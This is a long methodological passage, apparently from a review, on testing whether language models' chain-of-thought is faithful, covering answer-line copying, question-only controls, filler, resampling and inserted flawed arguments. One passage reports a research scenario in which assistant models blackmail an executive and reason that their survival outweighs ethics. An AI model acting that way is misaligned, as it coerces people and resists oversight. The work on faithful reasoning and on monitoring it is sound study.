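Calibration corrects for the answer a model favours before it reads a trace. Another problem with corruption tests is that many benchmark traces state the answer in their last line, so a model can copy it without following the steps above. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) measured how much this changes the results.

Suppose the triangle trace ends with "5 + 12 + 13 = 30. The answer is 30." A researcher who corrupts the last third of the trace may change the final line to "The answer is 31." If the model then answers 31, it may have skipped the reasoning and copied the last number, so the result doesn't show that the late steps matter most.

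### With and without the answer line

Garcia used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, and divided each solution into thirds. He corrupted one third at a time by swapping arithmetic operators, adding 1 to numbers and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". He then gave each question and its altered solution to Qwen 2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to answer. He repeated the test after replacing the answer line with a placeholder sentence.

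| Part corrupted | Accuracy with answer line | Accuracy with placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

When the answer line is in place, only the last third seems to matter. Removing the line reduces the loss from corrupting the last third from 76 points to 4, and corrupting the middle third then causes the largest loss, at 6 points. Garcia reports both the 76-point and 4-point losses for the same 300 problems, but the accuracies he prints for the original format come from a set of 100.

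The answer line therefore accounts for most of the original effect, but the test doesn't show that late steps are unimportant. In a five-step solution, the last third is only one or two steps. If one of them is the placeholder, which has no numbers to change, there is little left to corrupt, which would partly explain a small loss.

The placeholder can also affect the model. In another experiment without the answer line, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 58% of problems, compared with 96% in this one. The larger Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers when the placeholder was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With a more neutral placeholder, it scored 27%, and corrupting the last third raised its accuracy by 12 points. A researcher who replaces the answer line should measure a new baseline and try several replacements.

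The pattern also appears outside school mathematics. On 100 competition problems, corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69% to 6%. When Garcia replaced the stated answers instead, accuracy fell only from 54% to 51%. On 150 commonsense questions with answers in words, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy dropped from 82% to 29% when he corrupted the final step, which stated the answer, but not when he corrupted the step before it.

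Garcia presents his GSM8K test as a replication of the 2023 corruption protocol. But in the 2023 added-mistakes test, the model rewrote everything after the error, so the original answer line was gone. His criticism applies to tests that change some steps and leave the rest of the trace unchanged.

### When correct steps end in a wrong answer

The conflict test keeps every reasoning step correct and changes only the answer line, which now gives a wrong number. Garcia counted how often the model gave that number as its answer. This count is more informative than a flip rate because a default answer would rarely match the planted number. Given only the question, Qwen 2.5-7B produced that number about 1.5% of the time.

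| Model | Parameters | Correct with correct line | Correct with wrong line | Followed wrong line | Correct from question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 3 billion | 97% | 28% | 63% | 6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 4 billion | 33% | 0% | 47% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 99% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 100% | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 100% | 27% | 73% | 0% |
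| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 85% | 39% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 100% | 52% | 48% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 32 billion | 96% | 94% | 1% | 30% |

The models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed a wrong answer line 63% to 100% of the time, apart from Phi-3-mini, which was often wrong even with a correct answer line. Phi-4 followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model almost never did.

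The size of the decline depends on the scoring and the version of the test. The 100% rate for Qwen 2.5-7B comes from scoring that ignores minus signs, so an answer of −260 counts as following a planted 260. With strict scoring, the rate is 30%, although the model never gave the correct answer under either rule. The table also combines two versions of the test. When Garcia gave three Qwen 2.5 models the same 100 problems, constructed the same way, the rate was 59% at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion.

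Copying also depends on something besides size, since the rates for the three 14-billion-parameter models ranged from 6% to 48%. Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, doesn't seem to cause the copying. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line 90% of the time before that training and 59% afterwards.

Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table gives Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on 300 problems per cell.

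| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line has the larger effect, as Garcia emphasises, but the model also uses the steps. Correct steps raise accuracy from 2% to 40% when the answer line is wrong, but by only 5 points when it is right, because the model can already copy the answer. A test that corrupts a step but leaves a correct answer line in place will therefore miss most of the steps' influence and show false independence, caused by a stated answer instead of a default one.

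Researchers now run similar tests on much stronger models. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini reports that in about a fifth of trials across eleven frontier models, the answer stayed the same after a targeted error in the trace, so the trace did not drive the answer. This is strong evidence that the answer is independent of the trace only if the altered trace no longer states the original answer.

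The position of the stated answer matters as well as its content. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the trace to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time instead of 59%.

### Adding an answer line where there was none

Garcia ran the reverse test on 60 synthetic problems. Each problem's trace names the relevant quantities early, then calculates with them, but never states the final answer. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy was 8.3% with the question only, 16.7% with the trace, and 56.7% with the trace plus a line giving the correct answer. When that line gave a wrong answer instead, the model got no problems right and followed the wrong answer 62% of the time.

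One added line thus helped far more than the whole trace had. But this comparison counts less against the trace than it seems to, because the model may have been too weak to use these traces at all. Accuracies of 0.167 and 0.083 are only 10 and 5 problems out of 60, and the model missed 43% of the problems even when given the correct answer.

Phi-3-mini could use the same traces, and its results are more informative. It solved 80% of the problems with the trace and 23% without it. Corrupting the first third of the trace lowered its accuracy to 3%, while corrupting the middle or last third left it at 70% or more.

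Garcia argues that sensitivity to corruption follows the location of the answer text in both formats. But the first third of these traces contains the numbers needed to calculate the answer, not the answer itself, so Phi-3-mini probably calculated with those numbers. It must have relied on them heavily, because the question still showed the correct values. This is evidence that a small model can use reasoning when there is no answer to copy.

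### The question-only control

Before interpreting the effect of corrupting any part of a trace, Garcia requires evidence that the trace helps at all. For N questions q_i with traces c_i and correct answers a_i, he compares two accuracies:

accuracy with trace = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(q_i, c_i) = a_i]

question-only accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(q_i) = a_i]

Here f is the model's answer, and the bracket counts 1 when that answer is correct. The control requires

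accuracy with trace − question-only accuracy > ε

where ε is the smallest gap the researcher considers meaningful. A paired statistical test, which compares the two answers to each question, must also reject the possibility that the two accuracies are equal. Only then does the researcher corrupt position P and test whether

accuracy with trace − accuracy with P corrupted > 0

If this difference is also statistically reliable, Garcia calls the position "causally load-bearing".

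Suppose a model solves 95% of a set of problems from the question alone and 96% with a trace. If corrupting any third of the trace leaves accuracy at about 95%, the researcher can't tell whether the trace is robust or the model didn't need it. Garcia had this problem with an early set of easy arithmetic comparisons, which the models could mostly answer without a trace.

Qwen 2.5-3B passes the control easily on GSM8K, with 97% against 6%, but fails it on the synthetic problems. In the main test on the synthetic problems, it scored 18% with the trace and 8% without, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Garcia therefore treats the model's results on those traces as descriptive.

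The control is necessary for interpreting a small loss in accuracy after corruption. It is less necessary for a large loss, because the altered text must have affected the model even if the original trace didn't help it. A model can therefore fail the control and still be influenced by its trace. For example, the small models that spotted anachronisms gained little from reasoning but often followed misleading traces.

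Question-only accuracy also depends on how the researcher asks for the answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.1 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, without a reasoning trace. The model solved 46% when it could write freely, since it could reason again in its reply, and 0% when it had to complete the words "Thus, the answer is". With its original trace, it scored 88% to 89% either way, so the trace raised accuracy by 42 or 89 points, depending on the format. A researcher who forces an immediate answer in the corruption test should also force one in the question-only control.

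### Three prerequisites, and a stricter control

Garcia proposes three prerequisites for corruption studies:

1. A question-only control: show with a paired test that the trace raises accuracy above the question-only level.
2. Format characterisation: report where the traces state the final answer, and flag a fixed position as a possible confound.
3. An all-position sweep: corrupt the first, middle and last parts separately and report every result, significant or not.

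When the answer always appears in the same place, he also recommends replacing it with a neutral placeholder and repeating the sweep. If the most sensitive position changes, the original result was due largely to the stated answer.

Replacing the answer line may not be enough, because the calculation just before it often ends in the same number. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested this on GSM8K with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. When a wrong number came last with no phrase presenting it as the answer, Qwen 2.5-1.5B still gave that number 45% of the time. The rate was 89% when "the answer is" came before the number and 21% when "Note:" did.

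Liu's stricter control cuts the trace just before the sentence where the correct answer first appears. The table shows Qwen 2.5-1.5B's accuracy on problems it had originally solved.

| What the model reads with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete trace | 100% |
| Correct steps, with the final answer changed | 8% |
| Correct steps, cut before the answer first appears | 40% |
| The same, with a neutral closing sentence | 46% |
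| No trace | 11% |

Because the shortened trace never states the answer, the 29-point gap between it and no trace is a better estimate of what the earlier steps contribute than the 89-point gap for the complete trace. The estimate is conservative, since the cut removes the final calculation and the model has to do it without writing anything down. In about three-quarters of the problems the model solved this way, the answer was only one operation away from the last number left in the trace.

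The model did no better with a trace that ended in the wrong number than with no trace, even though the trace still contained the correct steps. A researcher who tested only that condition might conclude that the model couldn't use the steps, when it had just used the final number instead.

For Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy was 18% with the shortened trace, 8% with the wrong final number and 2% with no trace. For Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was only 6% with the shortened trace, but adding the neutral sentence raised it to 21%, so part of the loss came from the abrupt ending.

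A researcher can also avoid the problem by inserting an argument for another answer without stating that answer, as Cox and colleagues did in their misleading traces.

### Reading a trace and writing one

In all these experiments, a model reads a finished trace. Even if it copies the answer from the last line, the model that wrote the trace may have needed the steps to work out that answer.

To examine the writing stage, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write traces for 200 GSM8K problems, stopped it after each step and asked for its answer immediately. The model answered 1.5% of the problems correctly before writing anything, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the complete trace.

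He defines early commitment as the share of eventually correct answers that were already correct after the first step. It was 3.5% for this model and 4.1% for Qwen 2.5-7B. Each figure represents about four problems, and the error ranges extend up to 9% and 10%, so the true rates could be above 5%. But the gradual rise in accuracy suggests that the models worked out most answers while writing.

The same model copied a wrong answer even when it came after steps the model had written itself. Garcia took 147 traces that had led Qwen 2.5-3B to the correct answer, added a wrong answer line to each, and asked again. The model gave that wrong answer 69% of the time, similar to the 63% when the steps came from the benchmark's solutions.

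Early commitment isn't low on every task. On yes-or-no questions, Cox and colleagues could predict the final answers of the same two Qwen models from internal activations before the models had written any reasoning. For anachronisms and social judgements, the prediction method ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For logical deduction, where reasoning helped more, the figures were 69% and 78%.

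*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar difference between benchmarks. Answers to MMLU's exam questions, which mostly require recall, were often available from the start of the trace, while accuracy on the harder GPQA Diamond rose gradually. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues conclude in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* that models compute their answers to controlled arithmetic problems during the trace.

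A model can also settle on its answer after the first step but long before the last. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that 32% to 67% of the reasoning on harder benchmarks came after the answer last changed. Garcia's measure would not count these cases as early commitment, so the two findings are compatible.

Methods that read answers from a model's activations need care, because information can be present before the model would act on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that answers requested directly from the model usually became and stayed correct only near the end of the trace. Answers also can't always be read early. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports only 29% accuracy in identifying a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's final letter after a quarter of the trace,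 compared with 27% from always guessing the most common letter.

### Do larger models still copy?

Garcia tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on short mathematical traces that end in an explicit answer line. The effect had nearly vanished at 32 billion parameters. Without the answer line, Qwen 2.5-32B solved all 100 problems, and corrupting any third of the trace lowered its score by at most 2 points. His results are therefore a reason to doubt corruption studies of small models, but they don't show that studies of frontier models have the same fault.

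Garcia is the paper's only author, and several of his comparisons combine different problem sets, wordings or scoring rules. Liu's experiments provide an independent check on the central claim for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, but they conflict with Garcia's results at the next size up. In Liu's test, Qwen 2.5-7B copied a planted number only 9.5% of the time, against 59% to 100% in Garcia's. This could be because Liu added the wrong number after a step that still stated the correct answer, while Garcia replaced the correct answer line.

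Chen and colleagues' results for models with 32 to 671 billion parameters fit the decline with size. They took long traces that the models had written themselves and inserted three sentences with false answers for every statement of the true answer. Accuracy on the competition problems stayed at 91.3%. But the false answers were also easier to resist in this test, because the correct answer was still in the trace and the models could choose it instead.

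They also list the stated answer among the parts of a mathematical trace whose removal lowers accuracy. Larger models may therefore be good at rejecting a wrong answer but still depend on finding the right one in the text. A conflict test alone would miss that dependence, so a researcher studying a large model should also remove every statement of the answer and measure how much accuracy remains.

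## Replacing reasoning with neutral text or fresh samples

Cutting a trace before it states the answer prevents copying, but the model still has to answer from an altered prompt, and any of the alterations could change its answer. Suppose a researcher deletes "The hypotenuse is 13 cm" from the triangle trace to test the effect of removing that fact. The deletion also shortens the prompt and moves the later sentences closer to the question. Deleting the whole trace changes even more, because a model trained to reason first then has no reasoning between the question and its answer.

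To test whether a model uses the content of its reasoning, a researcher can replace the text instead of deleting it. Neutral filler removes the content but keeps the text's length and position, much as "N/A" can stand in for a question. A fresh sentence sampled from the same model also keeps the prompt natural.

### Filler of equal length

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, gave Qwen3-8B transcripts of group conversations and asked whether an assistant should speak up at that moment or stay silent. Speaking up was right in about 13% of cases. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B had a strong default toward speaking up and did so in about 99% of cases, compared with about a quarter when it reasoned first.

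They then compared the model's decisions after its full trace with its decisions in two other conditions.

| Condition | What the model reads | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | All of its reasoning | (reference) |
| Half trace | The first half of its reasoning | 27.7% |
| Filler | Neutral text of matched length | 40.3% |

Cutting the trace in half changed more than a quarter of the decisions, but filler changed even more. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking up, which is the default. Disturbing the reasoning seems to push the model back towards that default regardless of what the missing text contained, so the raw flip rate overstates how much the content mattered.

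Comparing the two altered conditions isolates the effect of content. Keeping the first half of the trace preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did, a gap too large to attribute to chance (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸). Mendi and Bent conclude that content has a modest but real influence. The 12.6 points measure only the first half's contribution, not how much of the 27.7% comes from losing the second half.

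The paper also describes the filler inconsistently, in one place as replacing the removed reasoning and in another as replacing the entire trace. Only the second version tests the first half's content, because in the first version both conditions contain it. Even in the second version, the half trace is shorter than the filler, so the two prompts differ in length as well as content. A fourth condition, with the first half followed by filler, would remove the length difference.

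The model's activations suggest that half a trace was often not enough because the decision to speak up or stay silent usually had not formed by the halfway point. A classifier was trained on these activations to distinguish cases where the model would speak up from cases where it would stay silent. Through the first three-quarters of the trace, it ranked a random pair, one of each kind, correctly 64% to 68% of the time, about as well as a classifier that saw only the conversation. At the end of the trace, its accuracy on such pairs was 98%.

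Mendi and Bent also tried to train the model to depend more on its reasoning. They gave it a bonus when its decision was correct after the full trace but different after a truncated one. In three training runs, the gap between half trace and filler was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points, no higher than the original 12.6. The bonus had no filler control, so the model could earn it by depending on the presence of reasoning text, regardless of content. Runs that rewarded only correct decisions gave gaps of 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. Because the results varied this much between runs, a single run can't show that a training method changed how much the model depends on the content of its reasoning.

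### Padding, position and length

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, used a similar control on models that steer cars and robots from camera images. They kept the markers that open and close the reasoning and replaced everything between them with padding tokens of equal length. Their score is

contribution of reasoning = log p(decision | image, prompt, trace) − log p(decision | image, prompt, padding)

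The formula uses the correct decision, not the one the model chose, so a negative score means that the trace made the correct decision less likely than padding did. For models that decide first and explain afterwards, Lin and colleagues enter "not applicable" instead of zero, because text written after a decision can't have contributed to it.

This design controls length and the presence of a reasoning span more tightly than cutting the reasoning does. But the score is a difference in log-probability, so it still depends on the model's default answer, and padding is a more unusual input than neutral prose because it normally only fills unused space in a batch. Their visual control, a black image, has the same weakness as the black patches that pushed a brain-scan classifier towards "healthy". Scores of this kind can also fail when a model is very confident. On the conversation task, Mendi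 and Bent found that a step-by-step probability score stayed near zero because the model put almost all its probability on one action whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted.

When a researcher removes a single step, the natural control is another step from the same trace. It should come from a similar position, because late steps are more likely to contain the answer. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, did this inside two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters. They used a standard attribution method to pick the two steps that seemed to influence the answer most, and set the activations for each to zero at one layer. Then they did the same to one other step at a similar relative position, and let the model continue each time. The effect of the chosen steps is

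effect = accuracy with the control step suppressed − accuracy with a chosen step suppressed

If the chosen steps matter more than others, most effects should be positive. Of the 70 nonzero effects, 33 were positive and 37 negative, about what chance would give. Without the control, a researcher could have taken any change from a right answer to a wrong one as evidence that the suppressed step mattered.

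The result provides little evidence about whether these models use their reasoning. The measure could be calculated for only 488 of 1,200 combinations of model, prompt and question, and it was zero in 86% of those. The controls matched the chosen steps in position but not in function, so a calculation might have been compared with a sentence restating the problem. The chosen steps could also include the one that stated the answer.

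The same study's main score measures whether a model with a neutral prompt behaves more as it does when told to reason (a positive score) or when told to answer directly (a negative score). The score combines six measurements, such as how uncertain the model is about each token, and many of them vary with the length of the output. To control for length, Singh and colleagues fitted a line predicting each measurement from the logarithm of the length and kept only the difference between the measured and predicted values.

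| Task, reasoning-trained model | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 2.37 | 1.87 |
| One-step arithmetic | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| Looking up a fact | 1.90 | 0.13 |

Before the adjustment, recalling the number of US states looked almost as much like multi-step reasoning as solving a word problem did. The two easy tasks had eight scores across both models and two software setups. Five were significantly positive before the adjustment, and one was afterwards.

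However, if reasoning makes the output longer, statistically adjusting for length also removes some of the reasoning's effect, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher who edits a finished trace can avoid this by making both versions the same length.

### Testing filler where the reason is known

It is hard to judge these tests without knowing which explanations are faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* addresses this with a framework called Causal Diagnosticity, which edits a model so that the reason for its answer is known. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one copy of the model is edited to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no, for different reasons, so the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

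A faithfulness test scores both explanations on the same copy. The test's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher, with ties counted as half, so random scores would average 0.5. The main experiments added the new facts to the prompt and used explanations composed to match them. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5-7B, then Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
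|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Truncation | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Added mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

Filler did best overall and was the only test to beat 0.5 reliably on every task with both models. The way the score works suggests a reason:

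filler score = p(answer | explanation) − p(answer | filler)

For two explanations of the same answer, the second term is the same if the filler is the same. It cancels when the scores are compared, so the explanation that makes the model more confident scores higher. Truncation has no common baseline because each explanation leaves a different fragment, such as "Satchel Paige profess" from one fact-checking explanation.

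The study's variations on the filler fit this account. The original version replaced every character with three dots, so longer explanations got longer filler. When a single set of three dots replaced the whole explanation, Qwen's score on fact-checking rose from 0.83 to 0.948. The score was also 0.948 with asterisks, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks, as expected if the symbol's effect cancels.

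Nothing cancels in a flip rate under filler, so these results don't justify using it to measure dependence. When the filler test recorded only whether the answer flipped, its diagnosticity on Qwen was between 0.44 and 0.50 on all four tasks, no better than chance.

Filler's lead also depends on the task, the model's size and the source of the explanations. On analogies, its diagnosticity fell from 0.93 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.36 at 32 billion and 0.22 at 72 billion. On counting, it was 0.66, 0.94 and 0.90 at the same sizes. When Qwen 2.5-7B wrote its own explanations, filler scored between 0.49 and 0.53. Those explanations often failed to mention the edited facts, so the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" may have been wrong.

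### Regenerating from the removed sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid filler by replacing a sentence with whatever the model might have written instead. For each sentence in a trace, they follow four steps:

1. Keep the trace up to the sentence and have the model continue 100 times, each time writing a new sentence in its place and going on to a final answer.
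2. Keep the sentence as well and have the model continue 100 times from there.
3. Drop the continuations from step 1 whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is 0 when they are identical:

importance = Σ p_without(a) × ln( p_without(a) / p_with(a) )

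The sum is over the final answers a. Suppose the model reaches the right answer 90% of the time with a sentence and 40% of the time when a different sentence replaces it, and all its wrong answers are the same. The sentence's importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) = 0.75.

This procedure largely avoids the problem of default answers. The model always finishes its reasoning, so it never has to answer from a prompt with missing text. If it tends to give a particular answer by default, that tendency is present in both groups.

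Forcing an immediate answer instead measures what the model can answer from the text so far. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first of those is a zero that doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model was heading for 20 until its thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. Regenerating the reasoning from that point showed a sharp rise in accuracy. Forcing an answer there didn't show the rise, because the model had chosen the right method but hadn't yet done the calculation.

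Forced answers and resampling therefore rank sentences differently. Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Calculations shifted the answer most with forced answers, but with resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Once the model has a plan, the calculation usually follows, so replacing one sentence of the calculation changes little.

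Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If each continuation is about as long as the part of the trace it replaces, 100 continuations per sentence total roughly 30 million tokens for one trace. One set per sentence is enough, because the continuations that keep one sentence also serve as the ones that replace the next. Forcing an answer takes only a few tokens each time.

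This measure is also noisy, because the divergence can't be negative and so chance differences always add to the importance score. With two possible answers, two groups of 100 samples drawn from the same probabilities would score about 0.01 on average. If only 10 of the replacement sentences differ enough in meaning, the average rises to about 0.055. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about 10 such replacements, and this affects sentences that a model nearly always writes in some form.

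Another problem is that the model may make the same point later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this by resampling each time the removed idea reappears, until it stays out of the trace. They tested this in a fictional scenario where a model acting as an assistant can blackmail an executive. Some traces included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to explain the blackmail. These sentences were the easiest to remove for good, taking about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the four models blackmailed the executive. Sentences that planned the threat had more influence. In the simpler test, which allowed ideas to return, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

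### Replacing activations instead of text

A researcher can also leave the text alone and remove the reasoning from the model's internal activations. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran models on two versions of each prompt, one with reasoning and one without. At one layer at a time, they overwrote the activations at the reasoning's positions with activations from the version without reasoning. They then measured how far the log-probability of the reference answer fell, counting any rise as zero. As a control, they overwrote the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning and averaged several such draws. From the two drops they calculated

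mediation index = max(0, reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. (The index is set to 0 when both drops are tiny, and a minimum denominator keeps small drops from inflating it.)

On questions from StrategyQA, the index averaged over all layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.007 for the much larger Phi-4 and 0.000 for Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning matters more than size, and that models with an index near zero may answer without using their reasoning text.

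Twenty questions per model is a small sample for that conclusion, and the "reasoning" in these prompts was mostly background facts and subquestions from the dataset, not text the models had written. A low index is also ambiguous, according to the paper. An early layer may have already copied information from the reasoning to other positions, and overwriting the original positions would not remove those copies.

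The control is also uninformative when its random positions fall in the question. Both versions of the prompt begin with the same question, and these models process text from left to right, so the activations there are identical and overwriting them changes nothing. The control drop is then 0, and the index is 1 whether the reasoning drop is 0.002 or 2. The two versions also differ in length, so a position that holds reasoning in one may hold the answer line in the other, or nothing. A version with neutral filler in place of the reasoning would line up the positions and give a better source of replacement activations.

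### Filler as unfamiliar input

When a model's answer changes after filler such as a row of dots replaces its reasoning, the cause may be the strangeness of the dots rather than the missing content. This clearly happened with Qwen3-8B, whose answers to easy science questions often changed when dots replaced its trace but rarely when the trace was cut. The dots Lanham and colleagues used had been mostly harmless, so filler that works in one test may still disrupt another.

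Unfamiliar text can also have too little effect. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. The rate of blackmail changed very little when these sentences were handwritten or came from other models or the same model's other traces. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and eliminated blackmail for some models and types of sentence. Judged only by the surrounding text, handwritten sentences had no visible effect 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. Part of the difference may come from what the sentences said, since the researchers matched them only by a general measure of similarity. Still, a researcher who inserts foreign text and sees no change can't conclude that the model ignores its reasoning.

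Familiarity therefore matters in both directions, but it is a bigger problem for some uses of filler than for others. The flip rate under filler alone is hard to interpret, since an answer can flip because the reasoning is missing or because the filler disrupts the model. Comparing two prompts that both contain filler is safer, since much of the disruption affects both. The disruption may not cancel completely, because real reasoning next to the filler could make the model less sensitive to it. Repeating the test with several kinds of filler, including ordinary sentences unrelated to the question, would show how much the result depends on the choice of filler.

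Resampling avoids unfamiliar text, but it can only test alternatives that the model is likely to write. If a model almost always writes that the hypotenuse is 13 cm, resampling will rarely show what happens without that step, whereas replacing the step with filler can remove it every time.

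## Inserting reasoning that argues for another answer

Filler and resampling both remove reasoning. A researcher can also insert new reasoning that argues for a different answer, the target answer, and see whether the model adopts it. Insertion lets the researcher predict the new answer, while removal lets them predict only that the answer will change, which any disruption could cause.

Suppose inserting reasoning that argues for a target answer changes 60 of 100 answers to four-option questions. If the new text only disrupted the model, and the model picked evenly among the other three options, about 20 of the changed answers would match the target. If 50 match, the argument's content probably had an effect, unless the target was also the model's default. On a two-choice question, the target is the only other answer, so we can predict only that the answer will change, as with removal.

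Inserting a line that states an answer also lets researchers predict which answer the model will give if it uses the inserted text, but the model can copy that line. If they instead insert an argument that stops before its conclusion, the model is left to infer the answer itself.

### How RFEval writes and scores its arguments

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) used OpenAI's o3 model to write a flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of the 7,186 problems they collected. For mathematics problems, they told o3 to pick a wrong answer, introduce an error by the second or third sentence, sound confident throughout and stop before the final calculation.

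One problem asks how many diagonals a regular octagon has, with 8, 16, 17 and 20 as the choices. The inserted argument starts with the correct count of 28 pairs of corners, but it contains a mistake in subtracting the sides and ends at 8 × 4/2. A model that finishes the calculation gets 16, but the correct answer is 20.

GPT-5 checked whether each argument was coherent, plausible and aimed at one wrong answer, and rejected 1,313 of the original 8,499. Human reviewers approved 90% of a sample, but only 65% of the code arguments and 75% of the mathematical ones. The octagon argument contains an arithmetic error, because it proposes subtracting 16 from 28, which gives 12 instead of 16. One legal argument violates the rule against stating a conclusion, because it ends by restating a wrong option in full, though without its letter.

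The model reads the argument as the start of its own reasoning and continues from there. Another model then labels which answer each part of the output supports. Han and colleagues call the model faithful on a problem if three conditions hold:

1. Its original output, without the inserted argument, is consistent. Each part supports the same answer as the part before it or explicitly identifies a flaw in that part.
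2. Its new output is consistent in the same sense, starting from the inserted argument.
3. Its reasoning or its answer supports something different from before.

They also drop every problem on which the model's original reasoning supported the target. The table shows how the conditions apply to a model that originally reasoned consistently to B and then reads an argument for C.

| What the model does next | Consistent | Changed | Score |
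|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the argument and answers C | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Points out the flaw and answers B | Yes | No | Unfaithful |
| Points out the flaw and answers D | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Reasons to B without mentioning the flaw | No | No | Unfaithful |

The second row is a problem because a model that openly rejects a bad argument and returns to its original answer counts as unfaithful. Han and colleagues describe self-correction as faithful and give an example, but the example fits their definition only if the model had originally reasoned towards, or given, a different answer.

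The benchmark also makes limited use of insertion's main advantage. Only the legal questions and 310 of the mathematics problems, about a fifth of the total, have more than two lettered options. Most of the others have two possible answers, such as true or false.

### What RFEval found

Han and colleagues tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On average, the models were faithful in 50.3% of cases.

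| Task | Faithful | Share of problems where the model didn't already support the target |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 24% | 63% |
| Mathematics | 28% | 87% |
| Questions about medical abstracts | 52% | 91% |
| Checking claims against tables | 58% | 75% |
| Judging papers | 58% | 47% |
| Logic | 58% | 74% |
| Law | 70% | 75% |

Qwen3-32B scored highest, at 73%, and Magistral-Small scored lowest, at 26%. Size had no consistent effect. Qwen3 scored 42% at 8 billion parameters and 73% at 32 billion, while OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 32% at 20 billion and 28% at 120 billion.

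Much of this variation may come from models openly correcting the inserted reasoning. Failure to meet the third condition, that something must change, accounts for 54% of the failures in mathematics, 51% in code and 75% of Magistral's. Han and colleagues suggest that in these cases the reasoning changed but the answer didn't. Their definition rules this out, since a change in reasoning alone satisfies the condition. If these outputs met the two consistency conditions, the model must have identified the flaw and returned to its original answer. Counting such cases as faithful would raise Magistral's score from 26% to about 81%, close to Qwen3-32B's 84% under the same count.

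This also affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that reinforcement learning can make models less faithful. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered MiMo-7B's score from 60% to 46% and Olmo-3-7B's from 61% to 51%. But the third condition accounts for 69% of the reinforcement-trained MiMo's failures, so the model may have become better at spotting and mentioning errors rather than less faithful.

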